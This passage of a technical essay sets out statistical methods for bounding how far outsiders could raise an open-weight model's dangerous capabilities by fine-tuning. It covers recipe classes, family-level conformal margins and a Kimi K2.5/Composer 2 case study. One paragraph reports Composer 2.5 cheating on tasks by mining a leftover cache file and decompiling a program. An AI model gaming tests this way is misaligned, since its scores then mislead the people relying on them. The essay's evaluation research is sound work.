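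A developer could forecast over recipes instead of requests, but the assumptions would no longer hold. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a similar forecast on 7,725 requests, made by paraphrasing 309 questions 25 times each. It uses a random 30% for fitting and the rest for checking, which makes the two groups alike. Outsiders' recipes will differ from the developer's in ways that a random split can't reproduce.

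A limit estimated from past results can fail when conditions change, as one did in the marathon. Einmahl and Magnus (2006), in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, estimated the best results possible with the knowledge, equipment and drug laws of the day. From the personal bests of 1,546 men, they concluded that the marathon record, then 2:04:55, could fall by at most 49 seconds, according to Tilburg University. At the 2026 London Marathon, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30, over four and a half minutes below that limit (220 Triathlon, *How likely was Sabastian Sawe’s world record at the London Marathon*, 2026). New shoe designs probably helped. Other limits have held, including the 9.29 seconds estimated for the men's 100 metres. But a tail fitted to old results contains no information about shoes that nobody has invented, and a bound fitted to known fine-tuning recipes has the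 same problem with a new class of recipe.

### Limiting the claim to named classes

No calculation on past runs can cover every future recipe, but a developer could limit its bound to certain recipes. For example, the bound could cover only reinforcement learning without continued pretraining, costing up to $5 million and done within 12 months of release. The developer can collect evidence for such a claim, and outsiders can check it. Wallace and colleagues came close to this in the gpt-oss study, where they described their attacker and tested mainly one recipe class but set no end date.

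Attackers do not have to stay within the recipe classes that a bound covers. The class that the developer left out may be the one that works best, and people who get poor results from the listed classes will try others. Legitimate companies do this too, as Cursor did when it built its coding model Composer 2 by continuing the pretraining of an open-weight model before reinforcement learning, a class of recipe that OpenAI's study did not cover.

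The objection is much weaker when a real barrier keeps people from using the excluded methods. If an excluded method costs $50 million and only a few companies could pay for it, readers know that only those companies could use it to exceed the bound. That barrier disappears if one of them publishes its result. A developer can also limit the claim by budget alone, covering every method that costs less than $100,000. Attackers can't evade that claim by switching to another method within the budget, but the developer has to vouch for methods nobody has invented. A claim limited to named methods is easier to test, but attackers can evade it by using a different one.

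Limiting the bound to a short period helps, though perhaps less than expected. If new classes of recipe that substantially raise scores arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance that none arrives within a year is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. If every such class would break the bound, the chance of a failure reaches 5% after about five weeks, before counting any other source of error.

### Leaving out one class at a time

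A developer can estimate how much an unknown class might add by pretending not to know about one that it does know. Suppose it has many fine-tunes of an older model and sorts them by class. It sets one class, $g$, aside and finds the best score among the others, $M_{-g}$. Then it compares that with $M_g$, the best score in the class it set aside:

$$D_g = \max(0,\; M_g - M_{-g}).$$

Suppose the best scores are 41 for supervised fine-tuning, 52 for reinforcement learning, 58 for continued pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and 43 for merging several fine-tunes. If the developer hadn't tried continued pretraining, it would have taken 52 as the highest achievable score, so the gap is 6 points. Leaving out any other class gives a gap of zero. For each base model, barring ties, only the highest-scoring class has a gap, which equals its lead over the second-highest. Averaging the four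 gaps would give 1.5 points, which badly understates the problem because attackers can choose the best class. The developer should keep the 6-point gap and repeat the calculation for other base models.

The best answer to the objection that the uncovered class is the one that matters is to leave out a known class of recipes, set the bound from the rest, and measure how far the omitted class exceeds it. Any excess shows the developer how wrong its bound would have been before that class was known. But the developer can't leave out a class that doesn't exist yet, and the next one may add more than any before it.

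Having few classes of recipes is also a problem, and testing more base models adds gaps for the same classes without adding new ones. Even if the classes were exchangeable, the largest of five gaps, one from each class, would cover the gap of a sixth class with a probability of only 5/6, or 83%. They probably aren't exchangeable, because people adopt a new class when it beats the old ones. It is therefore better to leave out the newest class each time, along with everything people learned from it, and measure how far its results exceeded the earlier ones.

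Nobody appears to have published such a test for dangerous skills. Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time, but they had designed the rest of the recipe with full knowledge of that choice. Their result is a good guide to which parts of ScaleRL matter, but a developer that used it to estimate the effect of an unknown class would set its margin far too low. Zhang and colleagues came closer by checking their curves against later models, but new base models had also arrived, so their results can't separate the effect of new recipes from that of new weights. A cleaner test would follow the same weights over time.

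### Saying that a class is not covered

The developer will be unable to test or estimate some classes of fine-tuning recipes, and it can say that the bound does not cover them. This exclusion makes the claim true, but someone deciding whether to publish the weights still has to consider every way the ceiling could exceed the bound, including through the excluded recipes.

The developer can deal with this by adding the two risks together:

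$$P(C > U) \le P(\text{a covered class passes } U) + P(\text{an uncovered class passes } U).$$

Suppose the bound holds with 95% confidence for the covered classes. As before, new classes arrive once every two years on average, and the developer thinks that 30% of them would push the model past the bound. The chance that at least one does so within a year is $1 - e^{-0.15}$, or about 14%. The total risk could be as high as 19%, so the developer can claim only 81% confidence for the model as a whole. To claim 95%, it has to raise the bound or shorten the period.

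Both the arrival rate and the 30% are guesses, but a critic who thinks they are far too low can say which number is wrong and recalculate the total. If the developer publishes only "95%" and a list of exclusions, readers have to guess how much risk the exclusions add, and many will assume they add none.

A developer can reasonably exclude methods that don't exist yet from its bound, because nobody can test them. It has less excuse for excluding continued pretraining, since any attacker with millions of dollars could try at least a modest version of it. A developer that leaves it out for lack of time hasn't finished testing. It should either finish before publishing the weights or assume that the first well-funded group to download them will try continued pretraining.

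## How much margin does an unfamiliar model family need?

A developer that can't try every recipe can look at what fine-tuning has done to other models. Thousands of fine-tunes are public, but many start from the same few base models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. If a forecast was too low for one fine-tune of Llama 3 8B, forecasts for the others were probably too low as well.

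*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, provides some direct evidence that related models share weaknesses. It used models from five developers to help choose its questions, which could have made the test unfairly hard for those models and their relatives. To check, the paper rescored each developer's models on questions chosen without that developer's model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Meta's models gained 0.12 in grammar, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. For Meta and DeepSeek, the gain remained after the paper left out the model that had helped choose the questions. The scores of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed, so the sharing is stronger in some families than in others.

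### Ten families or a thousand models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 fine-tunes, 100 from each of ten base models, and each base model belongs to a different family. For every fine-tune it records the forecast error, meaning the actual score minus the forecast. A *random-effects model* splits the error of fine-tune $j$ in family $i$ into three parts:

$$e_{ij} = m + f_i + g_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the average error over all families, $f_i$ is how far family $i$ differs from that average, and $g_{ij}$ is whatever remains for the individual fine-tune. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the family part and $\sigma$ that of the individual part. With $K$ families and $n$ fine-tunes in each, the estimate of $m$ has variance

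$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}.$$

Further fine-tunes of the same base models shrink only the second term. If $\tau$ is 8 points and $\sigma$ is 4, the standard error of the average is 2.5 points, about what 12 fully independent models would give. Adding another thousand fine-tunes of the same ten base models would leave it at 2.5, while adding ten models, one from each of ten new families, would cut it to 1.9.

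Even a perfect estimate of the average would leave the developer ignorant of its own family's $f$. The error for a fine-tune from a new family has variance

$$\tau^2\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right) + \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{Kn}\right),$$

which gives a standard deviation of 9.3 points. With the t-distribution's multiplier for ten families, 1.833, the 95% margin is about 17 points. For one more fine-tune of a base model already in the data, the developer would know $f$ almost exactly, and a margin of about 7 points would do. If it used those 7 points for a new family, the score would exceed the bound about one time in four.

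The 17 points cover one typical fine-tune, but a release bound has to cover the best one. A developer should therefore record a single ceiling for each base model, as in the example with 12 past models. A thousand fine-tunes of ten base models then supply only ten outcomes, although more fine-tunes help to measure those ten ceilings accurately.

### Leaving out whole families

The usual way to check a forecast is to set aside one model, fit the forecast to the rest and measure the error. This can easily miss the family part. In the example, $f$ could be estimated almost exactly from the 99 remaining fine-tunes of the same base model, so the typical error would be about 4 points. If the developer set aside the whole family, the typical error would be about 9 points. A developer with a new family needs the larger figure, and testing more individual models won't provide it.

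Anyone testing a forecast on an unfamiliar family also has to decide where that family ends. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) developed *Sloth*, a method for predicting benchmark scores across families. When they tested a forecast on a family of base models, they also removed the instruction-tuned versions from the fitting data. They didn't test *Sloth* on Llama 2 if the fitting data included Llama 3, which would have meant using newer models to predict older ones.

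Few published studies report prediction errors for whole model families that were held out. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicted models' full scores on six tests from their answers to a tenth of the questions, holding out one family at a time, such as Qwen's, Google's or Meta's models. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 1.9 to 5.4 points across eight methods. These predictions used the new model's own answers to part of the test, a big advantage over a developer trying to predict what strangers will achieve by fine-tuning. The pretraining forecasts by Hu and colleagues may be a better guide to how much unfamiliarity increases error. There, the usual formula's errors were about four times as large on models with a different design and different training data.

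### Learning about a family from its small models

Developers often train a family of models in several sizes, and we can learn something about the large ones from the small ones. Maia Polo and colleagues gave each family its own starting level for skills such as reasoning, but assumed that extra parameters and training data raise those skills at the same rate in every family. The starting level accounts for factors their formula leaves out, including data quality, and testing one model from the family is enough to estimate it.

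*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* turns this idea into a full probability model. Each family $l$ has a hidden set of levels $\alpha_l$, one for each of four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. The skills of model $i$ in that family are

$$\theta_i = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ contains the logarithms of the model's parameter count and training tokens, plus their product. The expected score on a test is

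$$\mu = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-(\lambda^{\top}\theta_i + b)}}.$$

The weights $\lambda$ describe how much the test depends on each skill, $b$ sets how easy it is, and $\gamma$ is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 with four answer choices. The actual score follows a *beta distribution* around the expected score $\mu$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+\phi)$, so a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. If $\phi$ is 50, the standard deviation is 7 points when the expected score is 50% and 3 points when it is 95%.

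To predict an untested model's score, the researchers randomly draw the shared parameters from their estimated distribution, then the family's levels from the values that fit its tested members, then a score from the beta distribution. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the prediction interval. A developer that wanted a release bound would use the 95th percentile of those scores.

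Testing small members of a new family can reduce the margin it needs. Consider a test with no guessing that depends on one skill, where an average family would score 50% and one unit of skill adds 1 to the log-odds. The framework assumes that family levels follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Before anyone tests a member of the new family, the 95th percentile of its expected score is 84%. If tests of small members narrow the standard deviation to 0.3 and show that the family is average, the 95th percentile falls to 62%. Neither figure includes the beta scatter, which adds further uncertainty.

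The researchers tested their 95% intervals on models from six families, including Qwen 2 72B and Llama 3 70B, after fitting the framework to data that included smaller members of each family. They report that nearly all the intervals contained the true score, but they don't give a percentage. Six families are too few to establish 95% coverage. Even if the intervals had held for all six, a method that works for only 61% of families would get the same result about one time in 20.

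Most intervals were narrow, but they were wide for graduate-level science and for reasoning over long stories, where scores don't rise consistently with model size. Most of the width came from the scatter of scores around the curve, so more data of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much. Letting the scatter vary with model size and training data narrowed some intervals and widened others.

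A separate comparison gives a rough idea of what it is worth to know the family. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Test | Compute alone | Compute plus a level for each family | The four-skill framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 tests | 14.2 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Following exact instructions | 19.7 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| Reasoning over long stories | 25.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 8.5 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
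| Hard competition mathematics | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.4 |

The researchers write that they excluded the test models' families from the fitting data, but a family's level has to come from some tested member. The "compute alone" column is therefore probably closest to the error for an untested family.

The researchers also count families generously, sorting 285 models into 170 families because they treat a fine-tuned model as a different family from its base model. Many of the 170 are fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B. The researchers explain that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict across families, and a developer making a release claim has to bound that effect. Small base models help predict a large base model's score, but they are weaker evidence of how much outsiders could raise that score by fine-tuning.

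The researchers describe their families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. Their 95% figure therefore depends on the new family's levels coming from the same normal distribution as the old ones. That may not hold, because developers usually design a new family to beat the existing ones.

### Why 19 families is the minimum

Conformal methods don't have to assume a bell curve, but they need more families. Dunn and colleagues distinguish between predicting another case from a group already in the data and predicting one from a new group. For a new group, one of their methods picks one case at random from each past group and applies the usual rank rule to those cases. This is valid if the groups are exchangeable, but it ignores most of the data. On one simulated dataset with 100 groups, the lower end of the interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7 depending on which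 cases the method picked.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses every case but gives each family the same total weight. With $K$ past families, each gets a weight of $1/(K+1)$, which its members share equally. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to the new family, whose errors the method treats as infinitely large because nobody has seen them. The margin is the smallest number such that errors at or below it have a total weight of at least 0.95.

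A finite margin exists only if the past families alone carry that much weight:

$$\frac{K}{K+1} \ge 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad K \ge 19.$$

With ten families, the highest level a developer can claim is 91%, even if each family has a thousand fine-tunes. The random-effects calculation gave a 95% margin from ten families only by assuming a shape for the distribution of differences between them. With exactly 19 families, the 95% margin is the largest error in the dataset, so a single outlier can determine it. With 39, the developer can ignore the largest errors, up to the total weight of one family.

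The exact minimum varies slightly with the method. One version by Dunn and colleagues needs 20 families, because it keeps any outcome that is exactly on the 5% line. Their two-sided intervals need 39. These counts exclude the families the developer used to fit its forecast, unless the developer uses a more complicated method that reuses the data. Maia Polo and colleagues assembled 30 families with ordinary benchmark scores. If a developer fitted its forecast on half of them, the other 15 would support a bound at just under 94%. Public results on dangerous skills after worst-case fine-tuning cover only a few families.

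The guarantee also applies to one randomly chosen member of the new family. If the data consists of individual fine-tunes, the bound covers a random fine-tune and not the best one, so the developer needs to enter ceilings here too. A developer that wants one margin to hold for several sizes released at once should use the largest error from each past family.

With few families, the margin is wide as well as uncertain. Lee and colleagues simulated 80% intervals, using half of the groups to fit the forecast. Their intervals were 41% wider on average with 20 groups than with 100, and covered 86% of new cases with 20 groups. An older method that sets no weight aside for the new group gave narrower intervals with 20 groups, but they covered only 77% of new cases.

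A developer can do better if it has already tested some members of the new family. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of those members to adjust the forecast and the rest to help set the margin. The method picks one past family at random as a "donor", assumes that the new family will be the same size as the donor, and drops the donor from the calculation. The infinite error then stands only for the untested members. If every family has six members and the developer has tested four from the new family, ten past families are enough for a finite 95% margin.

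That saving depends on assumptions that often fail for AI models. The tested members must resemble random draws from their family, but a developer usually tests the small versions to predict the largest. A family's size must also be unrelated to how its members behave. But people fine-tune a base model more often when it responds well to fine-tuning, so the families with the most members may also have the highest ceilings.

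### Past the largest model

When a new family resembles the earlier ones in size, compute and design, predicting its ceiling is a kind of interpolation, and exchangeability is at least arguable. But if the new model used ten times as much compute as any earlier open model, or has an architecture that nobody has released before, the developer knows in advance that it is not exchangeable with the earlier families. In that case, none of the coverage guarantees above applies, however many families are in the data.

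Researchers usually stay within the range of their data. Zhang and colleagues did so when they checked each leaderboard curve against the next period's models, and the latent-variable researchers limited their recommendations to at most 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. A developer releasing a record-sized model has to extrapolate beyond the available data.

Past data may not show which curve to extend. Zhang and colleagues compared an S-shaped curve, a more flexible rising curve and a step function, and found that their pinball losses on later models differed by less than 2%. Such curves can diverge quickly outside the data. For example, the invented curve from the discussion of compute levels off at 70%. Another S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% can stay within about 3 points of it from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations, but at $10^{25}$ the first predicts 69%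 and the second 83%.

### Allowing for the difference

A developer that knows how future models will differ from past ones can reweight its past results to match. For this to carry a guarantee, *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) requires the developer to know the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more common each kind of case will be than it was in the old data. Suppose 30 past families were small and 9 were large, and large ones will now be three times as common relative to small ones. Each large family gets a weight of 3, and so does the new model, which is large. The new model then has 3 out of a total weight of 60, or 5%, which is just low enough for a finite 95% margin. If large families were instead four times as common, the new model would have 5.7% of the weight and there would be no finite margin. Reweighting cannot help if no past model was anywhere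 near as large as the new one.

A developer that can't state the ratio might still be willing to put an upper limit on it. If every possible error is at most twice as likely for new families as for old ones, and old families exceed a margin 2.5% of the time, then new families exceed it at most 5% of the time. Setting that margin takes 39 families. With a limit of four times, it takes 79. This approach protects against any difference that stays within the limit, but a new architecture could produce errors that were practically impossible before, and then no limit on the ratio would be believable.

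For a model that differs only in being larger, it makes more sense to fit several curves and start from the highest plausible one. In the example, that adds 14 points at $10^{25}$ operations. This gives the developer some protection against choosing the wrong formula, but the developer can't put a probability on that protection because nobody knows how often the right curve is among those tried.

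A developer could use its judgement and decide that families with a new architecture probably differ twice as much as ordinary ones. Doubling $\tau$ from 8 to 16 points would raise the 95% margin in the first example from 17 points to about 32. No data supports the factor of two, so the developer should publish the 17 points and the extra 15 separately, and explain why it added the 15. Critics can then dispute the 15 points without rejecting the rest of the calculation.

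## How should past forecast errors set the margin?

The 12 rises behind the 21.2-point margin were made up. To set a real margin, a developer needs a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Hardly any developer has published a numerical forecast of what others would get out of its weights. One exception is OpenAI's estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of a set of hacking challenges, but it concerns retries, not further training.

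The developer therefore has to reconstruct most of the errors by *hindcasting*. It makes a forecast now for a past model, using only what people knew on the release date, and compares the forecast with later results. The simplest forecast is that fine-tuning adds nothing, so the error is the whole gain from fine-tuning.

A developer can easily cheat at hindcasting without meaning to. In December 2026, it already knows that reinforcement learning turned out to work well on coding, so it will probably not choose a formula that assumes otherwise. The developer should fix its formula first, then apply it to every model on a list that it drew up without looking at the outcomes, such as all open-weight models above a certain size from 2025. It can fairly retest the old weights today because they haven't changed, but only with tools that were available at the time of the forecast, since later tools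 are part of what the forecast had to predict.

### Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2

One recent case is unusually well documented. In January 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. In March, Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on mostly code data, then trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, according to its *Composer* page.

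The table shows scores in percent. The first base score in each row is from Cursor's own *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The score in brackets is the one Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, with the gain measured from that score.

| Fine-tune | Time since base release | Recipe class | Test | Kimi K2.5 | Fine-tune's score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
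| Composer 2 | About 2 months | Continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 14.4 (10.9) |
| Composer 2 | About 2 months | Same | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 8.6 (0.7) |
| Composer 2 | About 2 months | Same | CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | About 4 months | Same | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 69.3 | 22.0 (18.5) |
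| Composer 2.5 | About 4 months | Same | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 79.8 | 14.7 (6.8) |

SWE-bench Multilingual consists of bugs from public software projects. CursorBench's tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers, and they have vaguer instructions and require much larger code changes.

Composer 2.5 is missing from the CursorBench rows because Cursor had replaced the test with a harder version. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the old version and 52.2% on the new one, where Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. Comparing the two headline scores gives a gain of 2 points from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, but the gain on the same test was 11. If the new version is harder by the same amount in log-odds for every model, Kimi K2.5 would score about 28% on it, and the total gain from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2.5 would be about 35 points. This estimate is rough because it links the two versions through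 a single model, but it is more accurate than comparing scores from different versions directly.

The recipe also changed between the two versions of Composer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to 25 times as many synthetic training tasks and to a method that inserts a short hint at the point where the model went wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt, which may contain hundreds of steps, so the model gets little information about which step to change. The improvement was available two months after Composer 2, for weights that had not changed since January.

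### Where does the gain start?

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 if Cursor's test of Kimi is the baseline, but only 0.7 points higher if Moonshot's is. Cursor trained Composer in the same harness it used for testing, so part of the 8.6 points probably comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools. Moonshot's baseline isn't neutral either, because developers tend to test their own models under settings that suit them. Cursor's harness doesn't always lower the scores of other companies' models, though. GLM-5, another open-weight model, scored 59.6% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness and 56.2% in its developer's own test.

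Cursor's comparison holds the tools fixed, so it better measures how much the training improved the weights. But the attainable ceiling allows any tools, so a developer forecasting that ceiling at release should start from the best score it can get from the unmodified model in any harness, here at least 73.0% and 50.8%. A developer that starts from a weaker harness will record a forecast error that better testing would have avoided.

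The choice of starting score can decide whether a bound holds. Suppose Moonshot had added the invented margin of 21.2 points to Kimi K2.5's Terminal-Bench score. If it had started from 47.3%, the bound would have been 68.5%, and Composer 2.5 would have exceeded it after four months. A starting score of 50.8% would have given a bound of 72.0%, which would still have held in May.

The record also has to list the budget beside each gain, or a developer will end up using a large company's results to set a margin for small groups, or the reverse. Cursor says that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. The other 15% covers Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, so Cursor used more than five times as much compute as went into the model it started from. The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could not have trained such a model from scratch,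 and so could not have afforded Composer 2.5's training either. If a bound covered only attackers like that, Composer 2.5 could pass it without proving it wrong.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Cursor's choice of base model is a reason for caution when forecasting from release scores. GLM-5 beat Kimi K2.5 on all three tests in Cursor's harness, but Cursor considered both and chose Kimi K2.5. It deliberately ignored coding-agent benchmarks when comparing base models. Cursor explains in its report that they predict final performance less well because reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's agentic abilities.

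Cursor instead compared the models on factual knowledge about code, the ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on its own private code. Kimi K2.5 did best only on the first, and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two. Cursor says that Kimi K2.5's efficiency on its systems also counted. Cursor reports a full training run for only one of the three candidates, so this doesn't show whether its measures led it to the right one.

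There is some better evidence for perplexity. Cursor gave three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. Because this compares only three versions of one model, it hints at which variable to use in a forecast but doesn't provide a formula. It also suggests that a bound covering reinforcement learning alone would miss gains that continued pretraining makes possible.

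Composer 2 is evidence against estimating the ceiling from the share of tasks that the released model solves at least once in many attempts. That share would be a good forecast of what the model can do after training if, as some researchers argue, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find occasionally. But during Composer 2's training, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rose. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, interprets this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. A developer that had based its forecast on repeated attempts with Kimi K2.5 might still have guessed too low.

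### Other entries for the record

GLM-5.3, which shares its base model with GLM-5.2, is another candidate. But Z.ai made both models, with its own data and full knowledge of how it trained the base, so the gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 may be larger than outsiders could have achieved in the same time.

For dangerous skills, gpt-oss would be the most useful entry, because OpenAI measured its own best fine-tune before release. Somebody would have to run the same hacking and biology tests on the strongest later derivatives, with refusals removed. The difference between the derivatives' best score and OpenAI's would directly measure how far a worst-case study falls short after a year.

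The Open LLM Leaderboard is the best source for practising the method, and it also shows the period in which each fine-tune appeared. But most of those fine-tunes probably cost far less than Cursor's.

### What the record gets wrong

Public records over-represent successes, because a company that spends a month fine-tuning a model without improving it rarely publishes a report. These missing failures hardly matter for a model that somebody else has fine-tuned successfully, since the ceiling depends on the best recipe. They matter more when some base models have no published result at all. Suppose 100 open-weight models were released and only the 20 that gained the most had published results. Under the rank rule, the largest of those 20 errors is a 95% bound. But it is also the largest of all 100, which makes it a 99% bound, so a margin based on it is too cautious for a typical model.

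Unpublished successes have the opposite effect. Criminals don't report their scores, and companies don't always mention whose weights they used. Moonshot's public statement about Composer 2, quoted in Willison (2026), came in response to reports that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. If nobody had noticed, the best-documented gain on any recent open-weight model might not have been attributed to Kimi K2.5.

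Leaked test questions make the recorded gain too small if they were in the base model's pretraining data, because they raise its starting score, and too large if they were only in the fine-tuning data. The Composer 2 report notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a related test, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official solutions from memory. CursorBench avoids such leaks because its tasks come from private work.

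But Composer 2's gain on CursorBench was also the largest, and Cursor had trained the model on the same kind of work. A developer should discount those 25 points as specialisation when measuring general ability, but probably not when setting a release bound, because an attacker would specialise too. The gain on a test the fine-tuner cared about is a better guide to what a determined group could add than the gain on a test it only reported.

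Training can also teach a model to cheat. Cursor describes how Composer 2.5, asked to rebuild a deleted feature, found a leftover cache file and reconstructed part of the missing code from it. In another case, it decompiled a program to recover what it needed. If a model does this during a programming test, its score overstates its programming skill. On a hacking test, however, finding such a workaround is close to the skill being tested, so a developer should count it.

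The most serious bias is that the best observed result is only a lower limit on what was attainable. Let $F$ be the forecast, $O$ the best result anyone has published, and $C$ the attainable ceiling. Apart from luck in the testing, $O$ cannot be higher than $C$, so

$$O - F \le C - F.$$

Each recorded error is therefore exactly right at best, and otherwise too small. A margin that covers 95% of the recorded errors covers 95% or fewer of the true ones. Collecting more models doesn't help, because every new entry has the same fault.

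The shortfall probably grows with time, because people move on to newer base models and the best published result for an old one stops rising even though methods keep improving. Cursor says it is already training a much larger model from scratch. If Cursor stops working on Kimi K2.5, the record for that model may level off near 69% on Terminal-Bench, and a reader could mistake that score for the most the weights can achieve.

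A developer can use this record to bound only the best score that anyone will publish within a year, which is a narrower claim that outsiders can check. To bound the highest attainable score, it has to add an allowance for unpublished and untried recipes and state that allowance separately.

### From errors to a margin

For past model $i$, write $F_i$ for the forecast at release and $O_i(h)$ for the best result published within $h$ months. The *signed error* is

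$$e_i(h) = O_i(h) - F_i.$$

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. The sign matters because a release bound fails only when it is too low, and a developer that ignored the sign would treat forecasts 15 points too high and 15 points too low as equally bad.

The developer collects these errors for a fixed $h$, sorts them and takes a high quantile as its margin. With 39 independent past releases, the 95% margin is the 38th smallest error. Each model should contribute one error for each value of $h$. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 give two errors for Kimi K2.5, one at two months and one at four, but they count as one case because one company produced both from the same weights.

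The margin must depend on $h$, since the best published result can only rise. For Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench, the error of a forecast of no gain over Moonshot's starting score grew from 10.9 to 18.5 points in about two months. A straight line through those two errors would take the score to almost 100% a year after release. That extrapolation isn't credible, but it shows why a margin based on two-month errors cannot support a 12-month claim.

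Claims about longer periods also have less data behind them. Suppose a developer has 39 past releases that are at least three months old, but only 19 of these are more than a year old. For a three-month claim it can discard the largest error, but for a 12-month claim the largest error sets the margin. Those 19 releases are also the oldest, from a time when people knew less about fine-tuning, so their errors are the least relevant to a new model.

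If the forecasts share a consistent bias, the quantile of signed errors corrects for it. For example, if past forecasts were 8 points too low on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% margin is $8 + 1.645 \times 6 \approx 17.9$ points. A developer could get a smaller margin by first adding 8 points to each forecast, but the bound would be the same.

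### Central bankers and energy forecasters

Economists have used past errors this way for years. The US Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation with a range based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method. The first step is to calculate the *root mean squared error* (the square root of the average squared error) of each of several private and government forecasters over the previous 20 years. These figures are then averaged across forecasters. The range extends one average error above and below the central forecast, and should contain about 70% of outcomes if the errors are unbiased and symmetric.

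A release bound needs a stricter margin. If 70% of outcomes fall inside a symmetric range, 15% fall above it, so its upper end is only an 85% bound. Coverage is worse when forecasts are too low on average. In the example with an average error of 8 points and a standard deviation of 6, the root mean squared error is 10, and a margin of 10 points would cover only 63% of outcomes.

Two of their findings carry over to open weights. First, different forecasters were about equally accurate, which suggests that most of the error came from events that none of them foresaw. If that is also true of AI developers, comparing several forecasts for one release will make them all look more reliable than they are. Second, the estimated uncertainty about unemployment, growth and interest rates became considerably larger once the 20-year window included the 2008 financial crisis, while the estimate for inflation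 changed little. The earlier ranges had come from an unusually calm period, and no one could have learned this from the earlier errors.

Lynn Kaack and colleagues, in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), compared past errors with expert scenarios as ways to estimate uncertainty in the US government's Annual Energy Outlook. The Outlook projects prices, production and consumption decades ahead, and actual values have sometimes differed from its projections by several hundred percent. It shows uncertainty through alternative scenarios, such as high and low oil prices, but doesn't give their probabilities. Kaack and colleagues fitted a bell curve to past errors and tested it on later years that they had not used for fitting. The curve gave better estimates of uncertainty than the scenarios did across a variety of quantities. For prices, they recommend measuring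 errors on a logarithmic scale.

A worst-case fine-tuning study resembles one of those scenarios, in that experts carefully describe a plausible bad case but attach no probability to it. The energy results suggest that adding even a crude error record would help. Such a record is harder to build for AI, because developers keep changing their tests, as Cursor did within two months, and can never find out the true ceiling on what fine-tuning can add. The Outlook covers the same quantities every year, and its forecasters can look up the true oil price afterwards.

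### Updating after each release

A developer can also adjust its margin as outcomes come in. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Let $\alpha$ be the failure rate that the developer wants in the long run, say 5%, and $\alpha_t$ the rate that it aims for at release $t$. Set $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if a later result passes the bound and to 0 if none does. Then

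$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

For each release, the developer sets the margin to the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, where $\alpha_t$ is the target failure rate. The step size $\gamma$ controls how much $\alpha_t$ changes after each result. Suppose $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\alpha_t$ starts at 5%. If the bound holds, $\alpha_t$ rises to 5.25%, which makes the next margin slightly smaller. If the bound fails, $\alpha_t$ drops to 0.25%, so the next margin is the 99.75% quantile of past errors. It then takes 19 successes to get back to 5%.

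The appeal of this rule is that it doesn't need exchangeability. Whatever order the outcomes arrive in, and however the world changes, the observed failure rate over $T$ releases satisfies

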